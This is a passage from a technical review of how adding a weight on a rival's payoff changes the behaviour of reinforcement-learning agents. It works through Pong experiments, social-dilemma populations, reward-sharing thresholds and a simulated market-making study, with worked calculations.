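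Schedules also complicate the use of stored experience. Many algorithms learn repeatedly from a record of past steps. A step on which both agents earned 10 gives an effective reward of 10 at s = 0 and 0 at s = 1. If the record contains only the effective reward, the agent keeps learning from rewards calculated with the old weight. Storing the base payoffs and recalculating the effective reward with the current weight each time a step is reused avoids this.

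### Scales, noise and extra rivals

An agent may act on a different harm weight from the one its designer set. Training programs often divide each agent's reward by its typical variation, to keep all the rewards at a similar size. Suppose a large trader's profit typically varies by $100 per round and a small trader's by $5. If the program scales these profits before applying a harm weight of s = 1, the large trader maximises r₁/100 − r₂/5. This is equivalent to maximising r₁ − 20r₂, so its harm weight in dollars is 20, while the small trader's is only 0.05. Both weights will drift if the program updates its estimates of the variation during training. The designer can prevent the mismatch by combining the payoffs first and then scaling the result.

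Changing the weight can also change how much an agent explores. Many agents choose actions at random but favor those with higher rewards, and a larger reward gap makes that preference stronger. For example, suppose one action earns the agent 3 and another earns it 2, and neither affects the rival. Under one common rule (a softmax with a temperature of 0.5), a self-interested agent picks the better action 88% of the time. With the competition parameter α set to 0.5, the agent's own payoffs count for half as much, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.5 and the agent picks the better action only 73% of the time. It earns less on average because it explores more.

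Writing the reward as r₁ − s · r₂ keeps the first gap at 1 but makes gaps in the rival's payoff larger. At s = 4, an agent choosing between two actions that differ only by 1 in the rival's payoff will pick the more harmful one more than 99.9% of the time, so it will rarely try the other. A useful control is a self-interested agent trained with its rewards multiplied by the same factor. If halving its rewards lowers its earnings as much as setting α to 0.5 does, the harm term isn't responsible for the loss.

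Outside a simulator, a firm may see a rival's sales but not its costs. Suppose a price cut reduces the rival's revenue from 100 to 90, and the rival responds by cutting its costs from 60 to 40, so its profit rises from 40 to 50. An agent trained at s = 1 on the rival's revenue would still receive a reward of 10 for the harm it appeared to do, and would learn to repeat an action that helps its rival.

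Random errors are less serious for a linear reward because they average out over many rounds, although a larger s magnifies them. In the angle method, they don't average out. Suppose an agent with a target of −45° gains 1 while its rival loses 1, which matches the target. If the estimate of the rival's payoff is 0 half the time and −2 the other half, the measured angle is either 0° or −63°. These measurements miss the target by 32° on average, so the agent is penalized even though its true payoffs match the target.

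With more than two players, harming one rival often helps another. An attack that costs the agent 2 and takes 6 from its only rival is worthwhile when s is above 1/3. If a second rival gains 3 by picking up some of the victim's customers, the rivals' average falls by only 1.5 and the threshold rises to 4/3.

Averaging rivals' payoffs can also lower an agent's reward when a rival leaves. Suppose an agent with s = 1 earns 10 while its four rivals earn 8, 8, 8 and 0. The rivals' average is 6, so the agent's effective reward is 4. If the rival earning 0 goes out of business, the average rises to 8 and the agent's effective reward falls to 2, though no other payoff has changed. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its weakest rival barely in business. Continuing to count departed rivals as earning 0 removes this incentive.

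### Why a harm term is not just a hint

Designers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. A football-playing agent rewarded only for goals may take a long time to score its first, so the designer might also reward it for moving the ball forward. But the agent may then pursue the extra reward for its own sake, for example by moving the ball back and forth.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how to avoid this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state of the game, and whenever the agent moves from one state to another, it receives the extra reward

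F = γ · Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the potential is 2 in midfield, 5 near the goal and 0 once the game has ended, and there is no discounting. An agent that moves the ball forward, back and forward again before scoring the winning goal gets 3, −3, 3 and −5, for a total of −2. Any other route from midfield to the end of the game also gives −2. The extra rewards can guide the agent along the way, but they can't change which policy is best.

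Ng and colleagues also proved that, among extra rewards based on moves between states, only this kind is safe in every environment. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for some learning algorithms, adding this reward has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is.

The result extends to several agents. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that giving each player its own potential leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, and that any other form of extra reward can change them in some games. The agents may still reach a different equilibrium. In the stag hunt, for example, better initial estimates for hunting stags could lead a pair to hunt stags when it would otherwise have hunted hares. A harm weight above 1/4, by contrast, removes the stag equilibrium.

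A harm term sums to −s times the rival's total earnings, which normally depend on what the agent does. In the game of chicken, which ends after one move, a potential would add the same amount to the agent's reward whether it swerved or dared. Against a driver who dares, the harm term adds −4s if the agent swerves and nothing if it dares, so the agent's best action changes from swerving to daring once s is above 1/4.

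The harm term changes nothing, however, if the agent can't affect its rival's payoff. The same is true in constant-sum games of fixed length, as shown earlier. If the agent can end the game early, the constant that the harm term subtracts each round can affect whether it does. Suppose two players divide 10 points each round and the agent gets 4. A self-interested agent does better by continuing, but an agent with s = 1 gets 4 − 6 = −2 per round and does better by stopping.

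A designer who thinks that weakening a rival is profitable can give the agent a hint by using minus the rival's current wealth as the potential. If the rival starts with 10 and falls to 4, the agent receives 6 during the game. When the game ends, the potential is set to 0 and the agent receives another 4. If the rival instead grows to 15, the agent loses 5 during the game and receives 15 at the end. The total is 10 in both cases, so the agent learns to weaken its rival only if doing so raises its own profit. If the programmer forgets to set the potential to 0 at the end, the totals are 6 and −5, and the agent's reward now includes a harm weight of 1 on the rival's final wealth.

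## What do deep learning agents do as the weight is varied?

Few researchers have trained deep learning agents at a whole range of harm weights. An early example is *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015), which used the video game Pong, where two players move paddles up and down to bat a ball back and forth. Each player had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates from the screen image how much future reward each action will bring.

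An agent that missed the ball always received −1, and the other agent received ρ, which the researchers set to nine values from +1 down to −1. If the base payoff is −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, ρ equals the harm weight s. When the rival misses, r₁ = 0 and r₂ = −1, so the agent's effective reward is 0 − s · (−1) = s. When the agent misses, its effective reward is −1 for any s. The nine settings therefore range from relative-payoff agents (s = 1) through self-interested ones (s = 0) to a team in which both agents lose 1 when either misses (s = −1).

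The effect of varying the weight depends on the base payoff. Ordinary Pong is a constant-sum game, with +1 for scoring and −1 for conceding, so adding a harm weight would change nothing.

The same conversion works for fighting games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward that weighs the damage an agent inflicts against the damage it receives, with two weights that users can adjust to make the agent more or less aggressive. If the agent gains 0.5 for each point of damage it inflicts and loses 1 for each point it receives, then s = 0.5, ignoring the bonus for winning.

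### Nine settings of Pong

Each pair of agents trained for 12.5 million steps and then played ten test games to 21 points. The table gives the averages over those games and, for the number of hits, also the spread between games. The agents see only every fourth frame of the game, and "frame" here means one that they see.

| Harm weight s | Hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
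|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 ± 535 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 ± 543 | 0.01 | 393 |

Splitting the reward into a contest and a shared interest, as in the first section, explains much of this. Every point ends with exactly one miss, so r₁ + r₂ is always −1, while r₁ − r₂ is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The effective reward for a point is therefore

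±(1 + s)/2 − (1 − s)/2

The first term rewards an agent for winning a point or penalizes it for losing one. The second term penalizes both agents whenever a point ends. At s = 1 there is no shared penalty. At s = 0 the reward for winning and the shared penalty are both 0.5, so the winner's total reward is 0. At s = −1 there is no reward for winning, and both agents receive a penalty of 1.

The penalty for missing makes agents reluctant to start a point. The player who has just scored must press a button to serve. If we ignore later points, serving raises that player's expected reward only when its chance of winning the next point is above 1/(1 + s), which is 50% at s = 1, 67% at s = 0.5 and 80% at s = 0.25. The agents waited longer to serve as this threshold rose. At s = 0 the threshold is 100%, so an agent that gains nothing from its rival's miss does best by not playing at all.

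Play resumed at s = 0 and below only because the agents acted at random 1% of the time. One in four random actions pressed the serve button, so an accidental serve happened every 400 frames on average. The serving times in the bottom five rows are roughly what we would expect from agents that never chose to serve.

Refusing to serve is good for the agents' base payoffs, because each serve leads to another miss. The relative-payoff pair served after 114 frames, 294 frames sooner than the self-interested pair. Its rallies were 2.84 hits longer, but that could make up for the earlier serves only if the ball took more than 100 frames, or about seven seconds, to travel between paddles. That is implausibly slow, so the relative-payoff agents must have missed more often in the same amount of time. Neither was exploiting the other, since they had equal weights and similar skill.

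Self-interested agents still had a reason to attack once the ball was in play. In a revised version of the study under the same title, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) point out that scoring earns no reward at s = 0, but it ends a rally the agent might have lost and gives the agent control of the next serve, which it can withhold. The agent harms its rival for its own benefit, so removing spite from the reward doesn't remove aggressive play.

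### Sudden changes and a possible dip

Rallies became about 66 times longer between s = −0.5 and s = −0.75. The agents had learned to keep the ball in play almost indefinitely by moving to the top edge of the screen and passing the ball horizontally. At the edge, a random movement can push a paddle in only one direction, so it is easier to correct. In Robohub's *How friendly is your AI?*, a popular account of the experiment, the researchers called the transition from competition to collaboration smooth, but the table shows a jump.

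The spread in the last two rows is large because the agents reached this arrangement in some games but not others. In the 2017 version, they never reached it in two of the ten games at s = −0.75. An endless rally would also be best for both agents at s = −0.5, because neither would lose anything. But they have to discover it first, and while they still miss fast balls, each does better by competing to be the one that loses only 0.5 instead of 1. They have less reason to compete at s = −0.75, where the winner loses 0.75 and the loser 1.

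The number of hits also falls and then rises as s decreases, probably for two reasons. When s is below zero, a smaller prize gives the agents less reason to attack, which makes rallies longer. When s is above zero, attacking is the best strategy at every setting, so hits may have dropped from 6.93 at s = 0.5 to 4.49 at s = 0.25 because the agents were less skilled. The rewards for winning and losing a point were half as large in total at s = 0 as at s = 1, which gave the networks a weaker signal to learn from.

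Tampuu and colleagues removed this difference in the 2017 version by rescaling the rewards so that their absolute values had the same sum at every setting. For s between 0 and 1, this keeps the prize constant, and only the fee varies. The peak in wall bounces at s = 0.25 then disappeared. Bounces stayed similar for positive s and declined from s = 0 to s = −1, as we would expect if angled shots are a sign of attacking play. The rise in serving time and the jump in rally length both remained after the rescaling, so they are better evidence about the harm weight than the dip in hits from the 2015 table.

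The experiment has other limits. The two networks learned independently, each treating the other as part of the environment, and they overestimated their future rewards. Evenly matched agents at s = 1 should expect to earn about 0, but both usually predicted about 0.5. Tampuu and colleagues thought that more accurate estimates might produce cooperation at a higher s. The ten test games at each setting also came from a single trained pair, so the ± figures don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

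Both agents always had the same weight, and it never exceeded 1, so the experiment can't show whether a spiteful agent would exploit a self-interested one. Robohub lists as an open question what happens when one agent competes and the other collaborates. The experiment also covered only one game.

### Populations from selfish to altruistic

McKee and colleagues tested weights on the other side of zero, from selfish to altruistic, in larger groups. They trained populations of 30 agents that played in random groups of five. In HarvestPatch, apples grow in patches, and a patch never recovers once someone takes its last apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a river. Each agent had a target angle, with 0° for selfish agents, 45° for those that aimed for equal rewards and 90° for altruists.

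The researchers trained four populations at each of these angles in each game. They also trained mixed populations, in which the agents' angles varied around an average. The table shows the group's total return per episode and a measure of equality, where 1 means all agents earned the same and 0 means one agent earned everything.

| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
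|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

As in Pong, returns changed unevenly with the weight. Cleanup agents earned almost nothing at 0° or 45°, while those in mixed populations with an average of 75° earned high returns. At an average of 60°, the standard deviation between populations was 335, larger than the average return of 319, which suggests that some populations solved the problem and others didn't.

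Pure altruists produced plenty of apples but shared them very unequally. An agent with a target of 90° is rewarded when the others get apples and loses reward by eating one itself. Most agents therefore left the apples, and a few specialised in eating them even though this lowered their reward. The total return doesn't show this inequality, so McKee and colleagues also compared the median agent. In HarvestPatch, it earned 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it earned 14.4 and 4.2, respectively.

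They attribute the difference to diversity, but the design makes this hard to confirm. There were no uniform populations at 60° or 75°, so the 75° mixture's success in Cleanup could come from its average angle rather than its diversity. At 45°, where there were both uniform and mixed populations, the mixed ones earned slightly more in total, but the gap was smaller than the variation between mixed populations. In a statistical test, greater diversity helped HarvestPatch populations with high average angles, but a similar test showed no clear effect in Cleanup.

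Within mixed populations, the less altruistic agents tended to get a larger share of the reward. McKee and colleagues examined one successful population in each game, both with an average target of 75°. The agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river and were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch. The less altruistic agents' larger share is probably not exploitation as defined earlier, since Cleanup agents earned nothing in selfish populations and the 75° mixtures shared a large return fairly evenly.

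### Below zero degrees

We can't extend these results to spite by continuing the trend below 0°, because spite would give agents a reason to fire the punishment beam, which selfish agents learned not to use. Each hit takes 1 from the shooter's return and 50 from the target's, so 12 hits in an episode would wipe out everything that the selfish HarvestPatch populations earned. The fall in return from 1,553 at 90° to 588 at 0° measures how much the group loses when agents stop looking after the apples, not how much it would lose if they shot each other.

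Like McKee and colleagues, Wei and colleagues tested no spiteful agents. They trained each agent on a linear mix of rewards, with a weight between 0 and 1 on its own reward and the remaining weight on the others' rewards, so s was never positive.

In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, four agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° trained together in versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. The agents walk around a map collecting cooperative or uncooperative resources, and when two of them meet, the resources they carry determine what they play. Under the paper's linear formula, the negative angle, −15°, gives a harm weight of s = 0.27.

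That weight is probably too small to reveal much about spite. Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is already best at s = 0. In this version of chicken, a player facing an opponent who dares loses 2 by crashing and makes the opponent lose 5, so the threshold is 0.4, or about −22°. In the stag hunt, a player who deserts a partner loses 2 and makes the partner lose 4, so the threshold is 0.5, or about −27°. A weight of 0.27 is below both thresholds, but it raises from 50% to 68% how sure an agent must be that its partner will hunt stag before hunting stag itself.

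The agents still behaved differently. Those with higher angles carried a larger share of cooperative resources, while four agents trained without weights ended up with similar mixtures. The researchers then froze the agents and trained a new, selfish one against them. In chicken, the new agent tended to swerve for opponents that dared and dare against those that swerved. In the stag hunt, it tended to cooperate only with cooperators. An aggressive agent would gain from the first response and lose from the second, as the theory of substitutes and complements predicts. But the experiment measured which resources the agents collected, not how much the agent at each angle earned, so we can't tell whether the −15° agent came out ahead.

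In a fourth game, which gave agents a more direct way to be spiteful, five players with angles from −15° to 90° could eat mushrooms of different colours. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to whoever eats it, while green and blue ones benefit other players. An orange one reduces the eater's reward by 0.1, freezes the eater for 15 steps and destroys each red mushroom with probability 1/4. The paper calls the orange mushroom spiteful and reports that agents with "low (or negative)" angles ate some.

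The harm weight probably doesn't explain this. If all five players would have shared the red mushrooms equally, the eater loses as much as each rival when it destroys them, which isn't worth doing at any s below 1. Even if the rivals would have eaten all of them, an agent with s = 0.27 would need to destroy about 1.5 red mushrooms on average to make up for the loss of 0.1, without counting the time it spends frozen. The agents may have eaten some of the orange mushrooms by mistake. The results come from only three training runs.

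Outside trading simulations, experiments with several positive harm weights still seem rare. Recent work more often compares a few settings. Villin and Dimitrakakis single out s = 1, 0 and −1, and *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* offers a choice between individual, fully cooperative and zero-sum rewards. Pant and Yu compared a reward that includes the partner's payoff with a private one. The private reward made returns less consistent across seven training runs, raising their standard deviation relative to the mean by a median of 0.12 in one class of environments but 0.03 in another.

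The available actions matter as well. In Pant and Yu's main benchmark, each agent chooses only how much to cooperate, so a spiteful agent could withhold help but couldn't attack. In an extension, each agent also chooses how much effort to spend on capturing value for itself.

### How much must agents share before cooperation pays?

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, looked for the threshold at which selfish agents start to cooperate. Each agent keeps a share k of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, who do the same. Its effective reward is

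k · own reward + (1 − k) · others' average reward

so s = −(1 − k)/k. (Willis and colleagues call the share s, but it isn't the harm weight.) The game's self-interest level is the largest k at which every agent prefers to cooperate. A low level means that agents must share a lot before cooperation pays.

The researchers started from policies that were hard to change, which they produced by training a single agent, adding others until the game was full, and letting them all learn selfishly. They then lowered k in stages, training for another 18 million steps at each value, and repeated the whole process five times. The estimate is the largest k at which the group's total reward was not significantly below the best they measured.

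In Commons Harvest, a seven-player game similar to HarvestPatch, the level was between 0.29 and 0.33. The agents had to give away about 70% of their rewards, which corresponds to a harm weight between −2.4 and −2. An agent could value its own apple about two and a half times as much as an apple for any one of the other players, but not three times as much. In Clean Up, also with seven players, the level was between 0.25 and 0.29, or a harm weight between −3 and −2.4.

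In Commons Harvest, the total reward jumped from 295 at k = 0.33 to 540 at k = 0.29, and sharing more did not improve it further. The standard deviation between runs fell from 171 to 45, because by k = 0.29 all five runs had recovered from overharvesting. In Clean Up, the total rose more gradually, from 3,646 at k = 0.33 to 4,613 at k = 0.25.

These thresholds depend on where the agents start. When Willis and colleagues began with agents that had only played alone, the groups learned to cooperate at a k slightly above the estimated level, but more slowly. As in the stag hunt, a weight can be enough to keep agents cooperating but not to move them out of a selfish equilibrium.

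Sharing rewards also produced an unusual division of labour in Clean Up, where one agent, after training, cleaned the river full time and ate no apples. That agent receives part of what the others earn if the sharing is a real contract, but its base payoff is zero if the designer only puts the weight into the training reward. In the second case, the group doesn't meet the definition of stable coexistence, even though its total return is high.

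In the mushroom game, sharing didn't raise the total. Willis and colleagues found that eating green mushrooms was the better strategy even for selfish agents, because it makes more of them grow for everyone. But the agents learned this only when the researchers added players gradually. Selfish agents that started with all five players ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and earned less. So when agents with higher angles eat more green mushrooms, as in the earlier experiment, the weight may partly be making up for selfish agents' failure to learn the better strategy.

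Researchers could use the same method to find how much spite it takes for agents to destroy their food supply. When Willis and colleagues trained selfish agents in Commons Harvest, groups of two to four kept the apples growing, while groups of five to seven ate them all. Researchers would start with one of the smaller groups and raise s above zero in steps until it also eats all the apples.

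## What happened when trading agents were trained for profit, for suppression and for a mixture?

In the same simulated market, Wang and colleagues trained one trading agent for its own profit, another only to reduce a rival's reward, and a third on a mixture of the two whose weight it chose itself. Against the same opponent, the harmful agent earned slightly less than the profit-seeker and left the opponent with less than half as much. The mixed agent earned the most, and Wang and colleagues conclude that an adjustable mixture lets trading agents coexist more sustainably. But the mixed agent's weight hardly changed between opponents, and none of the opponents was still learning.

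### A market with captive customers

The agents are market makers, which continually post a price at which they will buy an asset and a higher price at which they will sell it. The distance between a posted price and the market price is its offset. If the market price is 100, an agent with offsets of 2 buys at 98 and sells at 102, so it gains 2 on every order relative to the market price.

The market price moves at random, and the agents don't affect it. About 400 customer orders arrive in each test episode. Wang and colleagues don't state the number of steps per episode, but they report that an average of 27 steps had no orders, which is what we would expect from 200 steps averaging two orders each.

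Each order goes to one agent, chosen at random. An agent with offset d has a weight of exp(−αd), and its chance of winning the order is its weight divided by the sum of all the agents' weights. A higher α means that customers favour the better price more strongly. The study doesn't give the value of α, but the reported market shares fit a value of about 1.5, the usual setting in Wang, Ventre and Polukarov's earlier model (*Robust Market Making*, 2023). At that value, an agent that quotes 1 closer to the market price than its only rival wins 82% of the orders.

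In the 2023 model, a customer might not trade if the quote was too far from the market price. A lone market maker that ignored inventory risk did best with an offset of about 0.67. In the newer market, the weights are divided by their sum, so an agent fills every order, however bad the price, except for a few that exceed the agents' inventory limits. A lone market maker therefore loses almost nothing by quoting as widely as the rules allow.

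### One opponent and three rivals

The researchers trained Agent A first, with no competing agent in the market. Its reward was its change in profit minus a penalty for holding a large inventory of the asset, with an extra penalty at the end of the episode. A separate program, the adversary, set the order rate and the price volatility. The adversary's reward rose when a simple benchmark market maker did badly.

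The adversary doesn't seem to have made the market harder for A. In tests, A earned 24% more with the adversary than in a fixed market. Steps without an order fell from 27 to 17, which implies about 495 orders per episode instead of 400, also a 24% increase. Wang and colleagues see A's higher profit as a sign of a robust strategy, though they say empty steps fell possibly because orders were more abundant. The adversary may have sent extra orders because they increased the benchmark's inventory penalty.

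The researchers then froze A and trained three rivals against it, one at a time. B1 had the same kind of reward as A, so it was self-interested. B2 was a pure suppressor, with a reward equal to minus A's. B* chose a number ω between 0 and 1 at every step, along with its two quotes, and received

ω · (own reward) − (1 − ω) · (A's reward) − c · (ω − 0.5)²

The last term penalizes moving ω away from 0.5. Wang and colleagues added it to stop B* from collapsing early in training into pure self-interest or pure suppression. They don't report c, the size of the penalty.

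All the agents learned by proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Each trading agent saw only the market price, the time, and its own inventory and cash. It could not see its opponent's quotes or tell which opponent it was facing.

### Profits, market shares and spreads

The researchers tested the frozen agents in pairs, in a market with a fixed order rate and volatility. They also matched each rival against B1, with B2 targeting B1's profit instead of A's. The first figure in each table cell is for the first agent named.

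| Pair | Profit | Share of orders | Average offset | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B1 | 192.7 / 274.6 | 37% / 63% | 2.49 / 2.13 | 4.62 |
| A and B2 | 81.5 / 261.0 | 16% / 84% | 2.52 / 1.48 | 4.01 |
| A and B* | 172.5 / 285.5 | 33% / 67% | 2.53 / 2.10 | 4.63 |
| B1 and B1 | 218.8 / 222.8 | 50% / 50% | 2.12 / 2.12 | 4.24 |
| B1 and B2 | 104.6 / 233.7 | 24% / 76% | 2.17 / 1.48 | 3.65 |
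| B1 and B* | 215.0 / 218.8 | 47% / 53% | 2.15 / 2.13 | 4.28 |

Wang and colleagues call the average offset "quote aggressiveness", but a lower figure means tighter and therefore more aggressive quotes. B2 quoted far more aggressively than any other agent. The profit figures are averages of each agent's running total over the episode, so final profits were about twice as high.

Against A, B2 earned 13.6 less than B1 did, and A earned 111.2 less against B2 than against B1. B2 therefore gave up 1 for about every 8 that A lost, which is worthwhile at any harm weight s above about 0.12. This isn't exploitation as defined earlier, because B2 earned less than a self-interested agent did in its place.

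Two other pairings meet the definition. Against B1, B2 earned 10.9 more than a second B1 did, and the opposing B1 earned 114.2 less. Against A, B* also earned 10.9 more than B1 did, and A earned 20.2 less. But both gains are small relative to the standard deviations of profits in these tests, which were around 20. The figures also don't show how much the results would change if the researchers retrained the agents.

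### Is the mixture gentler?

Wang and colleagues argue that B2 succeeds through "rigid adversarial behavior", which strains the market, while B* gains a modest advantage and leaves its opponents better off. They describe B*'s adaptability as a "sustainable and strategically viable path for long-term coexistence". A kept more than twice as much profit against B* as against B2. A and B2 both lost money in 15% of steps, compared with 11% for A and B*.

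The mixed agent, B*, looks mild because the study compares it with B2, which was trained purely for suppression. B* clearly harmed A less than B2 did, but no less than B1, the profit-seeking agent. A earned 192.7 against B1 and 172.5 against B*, so adding a harm term to a profit-seeking agent didn't help A. B1's profit was almost the same whether it faced B* or another B1.

Wang and colleagues also point out that the opponents' Sharpe ratios were higher against B* than against B2. The Sharpe ratio is a measure of profit relative to risk, which they calculate by dividing the mean of the running profit by its standard deviation. If the running profit rises in a straight line from zero, the ratio is √3, or about 1.73, however fast it rises. All the reported ratios are between 1.64 and 1.86, so they mostly show that profits grew steadily and are little use for judging risk.

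### Why the weight settled near 0.7

B* chose an average ω of 0.697 against A and 0.695 against B1, which correspond to harm weights of about 0.43 and 0.44. Wang and colleagues interpret these values as a self-interested stance towards opponents that aren't hostile.

The reward formula offers a simpler explanation. The value of ω has no effect on the quotes, the customers, or anything that the agents observe. It only changes how the program calculates B*'s reward. We can therefore find the best ω for any given quotes by setting the derivative of the reward to zero:

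(own reward) + (A's reward) − 2c · (ω − 0.5) = 0

ω = 0.5 + (own expected reward + A's expected reward) / (2c)

If the result is above 1 or below 0, the best ω is the nearer of those two limits. The best ω is above 0.5 whenever the agents' combined expected reward is positive. Raising ω counts more of B*'s own reward and subtracts less of A's, and both changes help B* when both agents are earning. For example, if each agent expects to earn 2 per step and c is 10, the best ω is 0.7. If each expects to lose 2, the best ω is 0.3, which means a harm weight of 2.3. B* therefore appears kind when both agents expect to earn and spiteful when both expect to lose, even if its opponent behaves the same way in both cases.

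The penalty size c therefore determines how self-interested B* looks, and B* need not have learned anything about how to treat a rival. A and B* together earned about 4.6 per step. If we ignore the inventory penalties, the best ω would be 0.7 with c at about 12, and about 0.55 (s = 0.83) with c = 50. With c below 4.6, the best ω would be 1, and B* would have no harm term.

B* also had little chance to adapt to its opponent because it couldn't observe which one it was facing. The difference of 0.002 between the two measured weights is no larger than their standard deviation. B* never faced B2, so the study can't show whether it would become more hostile towards a hostile opponent.

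Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem in their conclusion, noting that ω "remains tightly coupled to the reward during training". They suggest that future agents could learn separately how to adapt their objectives to the market or the opponent. One way would be to hold ω fixed while the agent trains, measure the profit it then earns, and use that profit to choose the next ω. The agent could then no longer raise its score just by changing how the program calculates it.

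### Which quotes fit which weight?

The lottery also lets us calculate how an agent with a given harm weight ought to quote. Whenever it wins an order from its rival, it gains its own offset and the rival misses out on theirs. The order is therefore worth

(own offset) + s · (rival's offset)

A higher s makes each order more valuable, so the agent accepts a smaller profit per order to win more of them. The table below assumes α = 1.5, 400 orders per episode, and a frozen opponent that always quotes 2.5, roughly as A does. It ignores inventory penalties and averages profit over the episode, as the study does.

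| Harm weight s | Best offset | Own profit | Opponent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.03 | 272 | 165 |
| 0.43 | 1.72 | 263 | 119 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 239 | 85 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 160 | 40 |
| Pure suppressor | 0 | 0 | 11 |

For the offsets that B1 and B2 used against A, this simple model predicts all four profits to within about 10%.

B1's offset of 2.13 was close to the best choice for a self-interested agent, but B2's offset of 1.48 was far from the best choice for a suppressor. To take as many orders from A as possible, B2 should have quoted at the market price and earned nothing. Its actual offset was roughly what a relative-payoff agent (s = 1) would choose. So B2 seems to have made a large profit because it did not suppress A as much as it could have.

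B2 quoted about 1 tighter than A on both sides of the market. Because A's reward includes an inventory penalty, B2 could also have hurt A by leaving it with unwanted stock, but it would then have quoted tightly on only one side.

B2 may not have learned much. *ARL-Based Multi-Action Market Making with Hawkes Processes and Variable Volatility* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2024) used offsets from 0 to 3. If the later study used the same range, B2's average offset was almost exactly in the middle. An agent that always quoted an offset of 1.5 would have produced nearly the same results, so it would make a useful control.

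B*'s quote doesn't match its weight either. At s = 0.43 it should have quoted about 1.72 against A, but it quoted 2.10, almost the same as B1. It took a larger share of the orders than B1 because it placed its quotes differently on the two sides of the market. The simulator splits each batch of orders equally between buyers and sellers and makes any odd order a sell order, which produces about 249 sell orders and 151 buy orders per episode. Sellers trade at the agents' buying prices, so a good buying price attracts more business than a good selling price.

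B1's buying price was only 0.19 better than A's, while its selling price was 0.56 better. For B*, the advantages were 0.46 and 0.48. With these figures, the lottery gives B1 62% of the orders and B* 67%, close to the study's 63% and 67%. B* therefore seems to have earned more than B1 by competing harder for the more common type of order, which a self-interested agent could also have learned to do.

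The surplus of sell orders also affects how we should read the inventory figures. A held less stock against B2 mainly because it had fewer customers. Wang and colleagues describe A as conservative in this pairing because its inventory varied much less than B2's. But the agents together have to buy about 98 more units than they sell in each episode, and the agent that wins more of the sell orders ends up with more of the extra units. In all six pairings, the two agents' inventory figures add up to about 29, almost the same as the figure for one agent trading alone.

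### If the opponent could respond

A learned to quote without competitors, in a market where wide quotes lost no customers. A was then frozen, so it kept quoting an offset of about 2.5 while B2 quoted 1.48 and took 84% of the orders. If A could adapt to B2's quotes, its best offset would be about 1.41. The model predicts that this would raise A's profit from about 82 to 148 and lower B2's from 261 to 140.

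The two B1 agents were not in equilibrium either. Each quoted 2.12 but could have earned more against the other by quoting about 1.78. In the model, a self-interested agent that has adapted to B1 earns a profit of 222, compared with 214 for an agent quoting as B2 did. An agent therefore wouldn't need a harm term to exploit B1's wide quotes in the way B2 seemed to.

Two self-interested agents that both kept adapting would settle at an offset of 2/α, or 1.33. The next table shows the equilibrium offsets and profits for several pairs in the same simplified market.

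| Pair | Offsets | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both self-interested | 1.33 / 1.33 | 133 / 133 |
| Self-interested and s = 1 | 1.06 / 0.72 | 80 / 90 |
| Self-interested and pure suppressor | 0.85 / 0 | 37 / 0 |
| Both s = 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 93 / 93 |
| Both s = 1 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 67 / 67 |
| Both pure suppressors | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

When both agents have the same weight s, each earns 133/(1 + s). A relative-payoff agent facing a self-interested one still earns more than its opponent, but it earns 43 less than it would without the harm term. Quoting is a form of price competition, so the harm term lowers the agent's own profit, as it did for the price-setting firms earlier.

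These predictions are about equilibrium, which learning agents may not reach. The study doesn't test whether they do, because it never lets both agents in a pair keep learning and never matches B2 against B2 or B* against B*. It also has no sweep of fixed weights, so we can't tell whether B* benefits from choosing its weight at every step rather than holding it at s = 0.43 throughout training.

### What later studies add

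The study has drawn few direct replies. *When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites it among models in which learning market makers can settle into persistently wide quotes. This description fits the two B1 agents, whose offsets were well above the equilibrium value of 1.33. But B1 had trained only against the frozen A, so the wide quotes don't necessarily mean that the two agents had learned to cooperate. Wang and colleagues found no evidence of collusion.

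Wu and colleagues warn that tests that hold market makers' strategies fixed measure only the effect of a change before the market makers adapt. They studied trading venues that send more orders to whoever offers the best prices. They trained 20 separate populations of ten market makers, saved each population, and then let copies of it adapt to different versions of the venue's rule.

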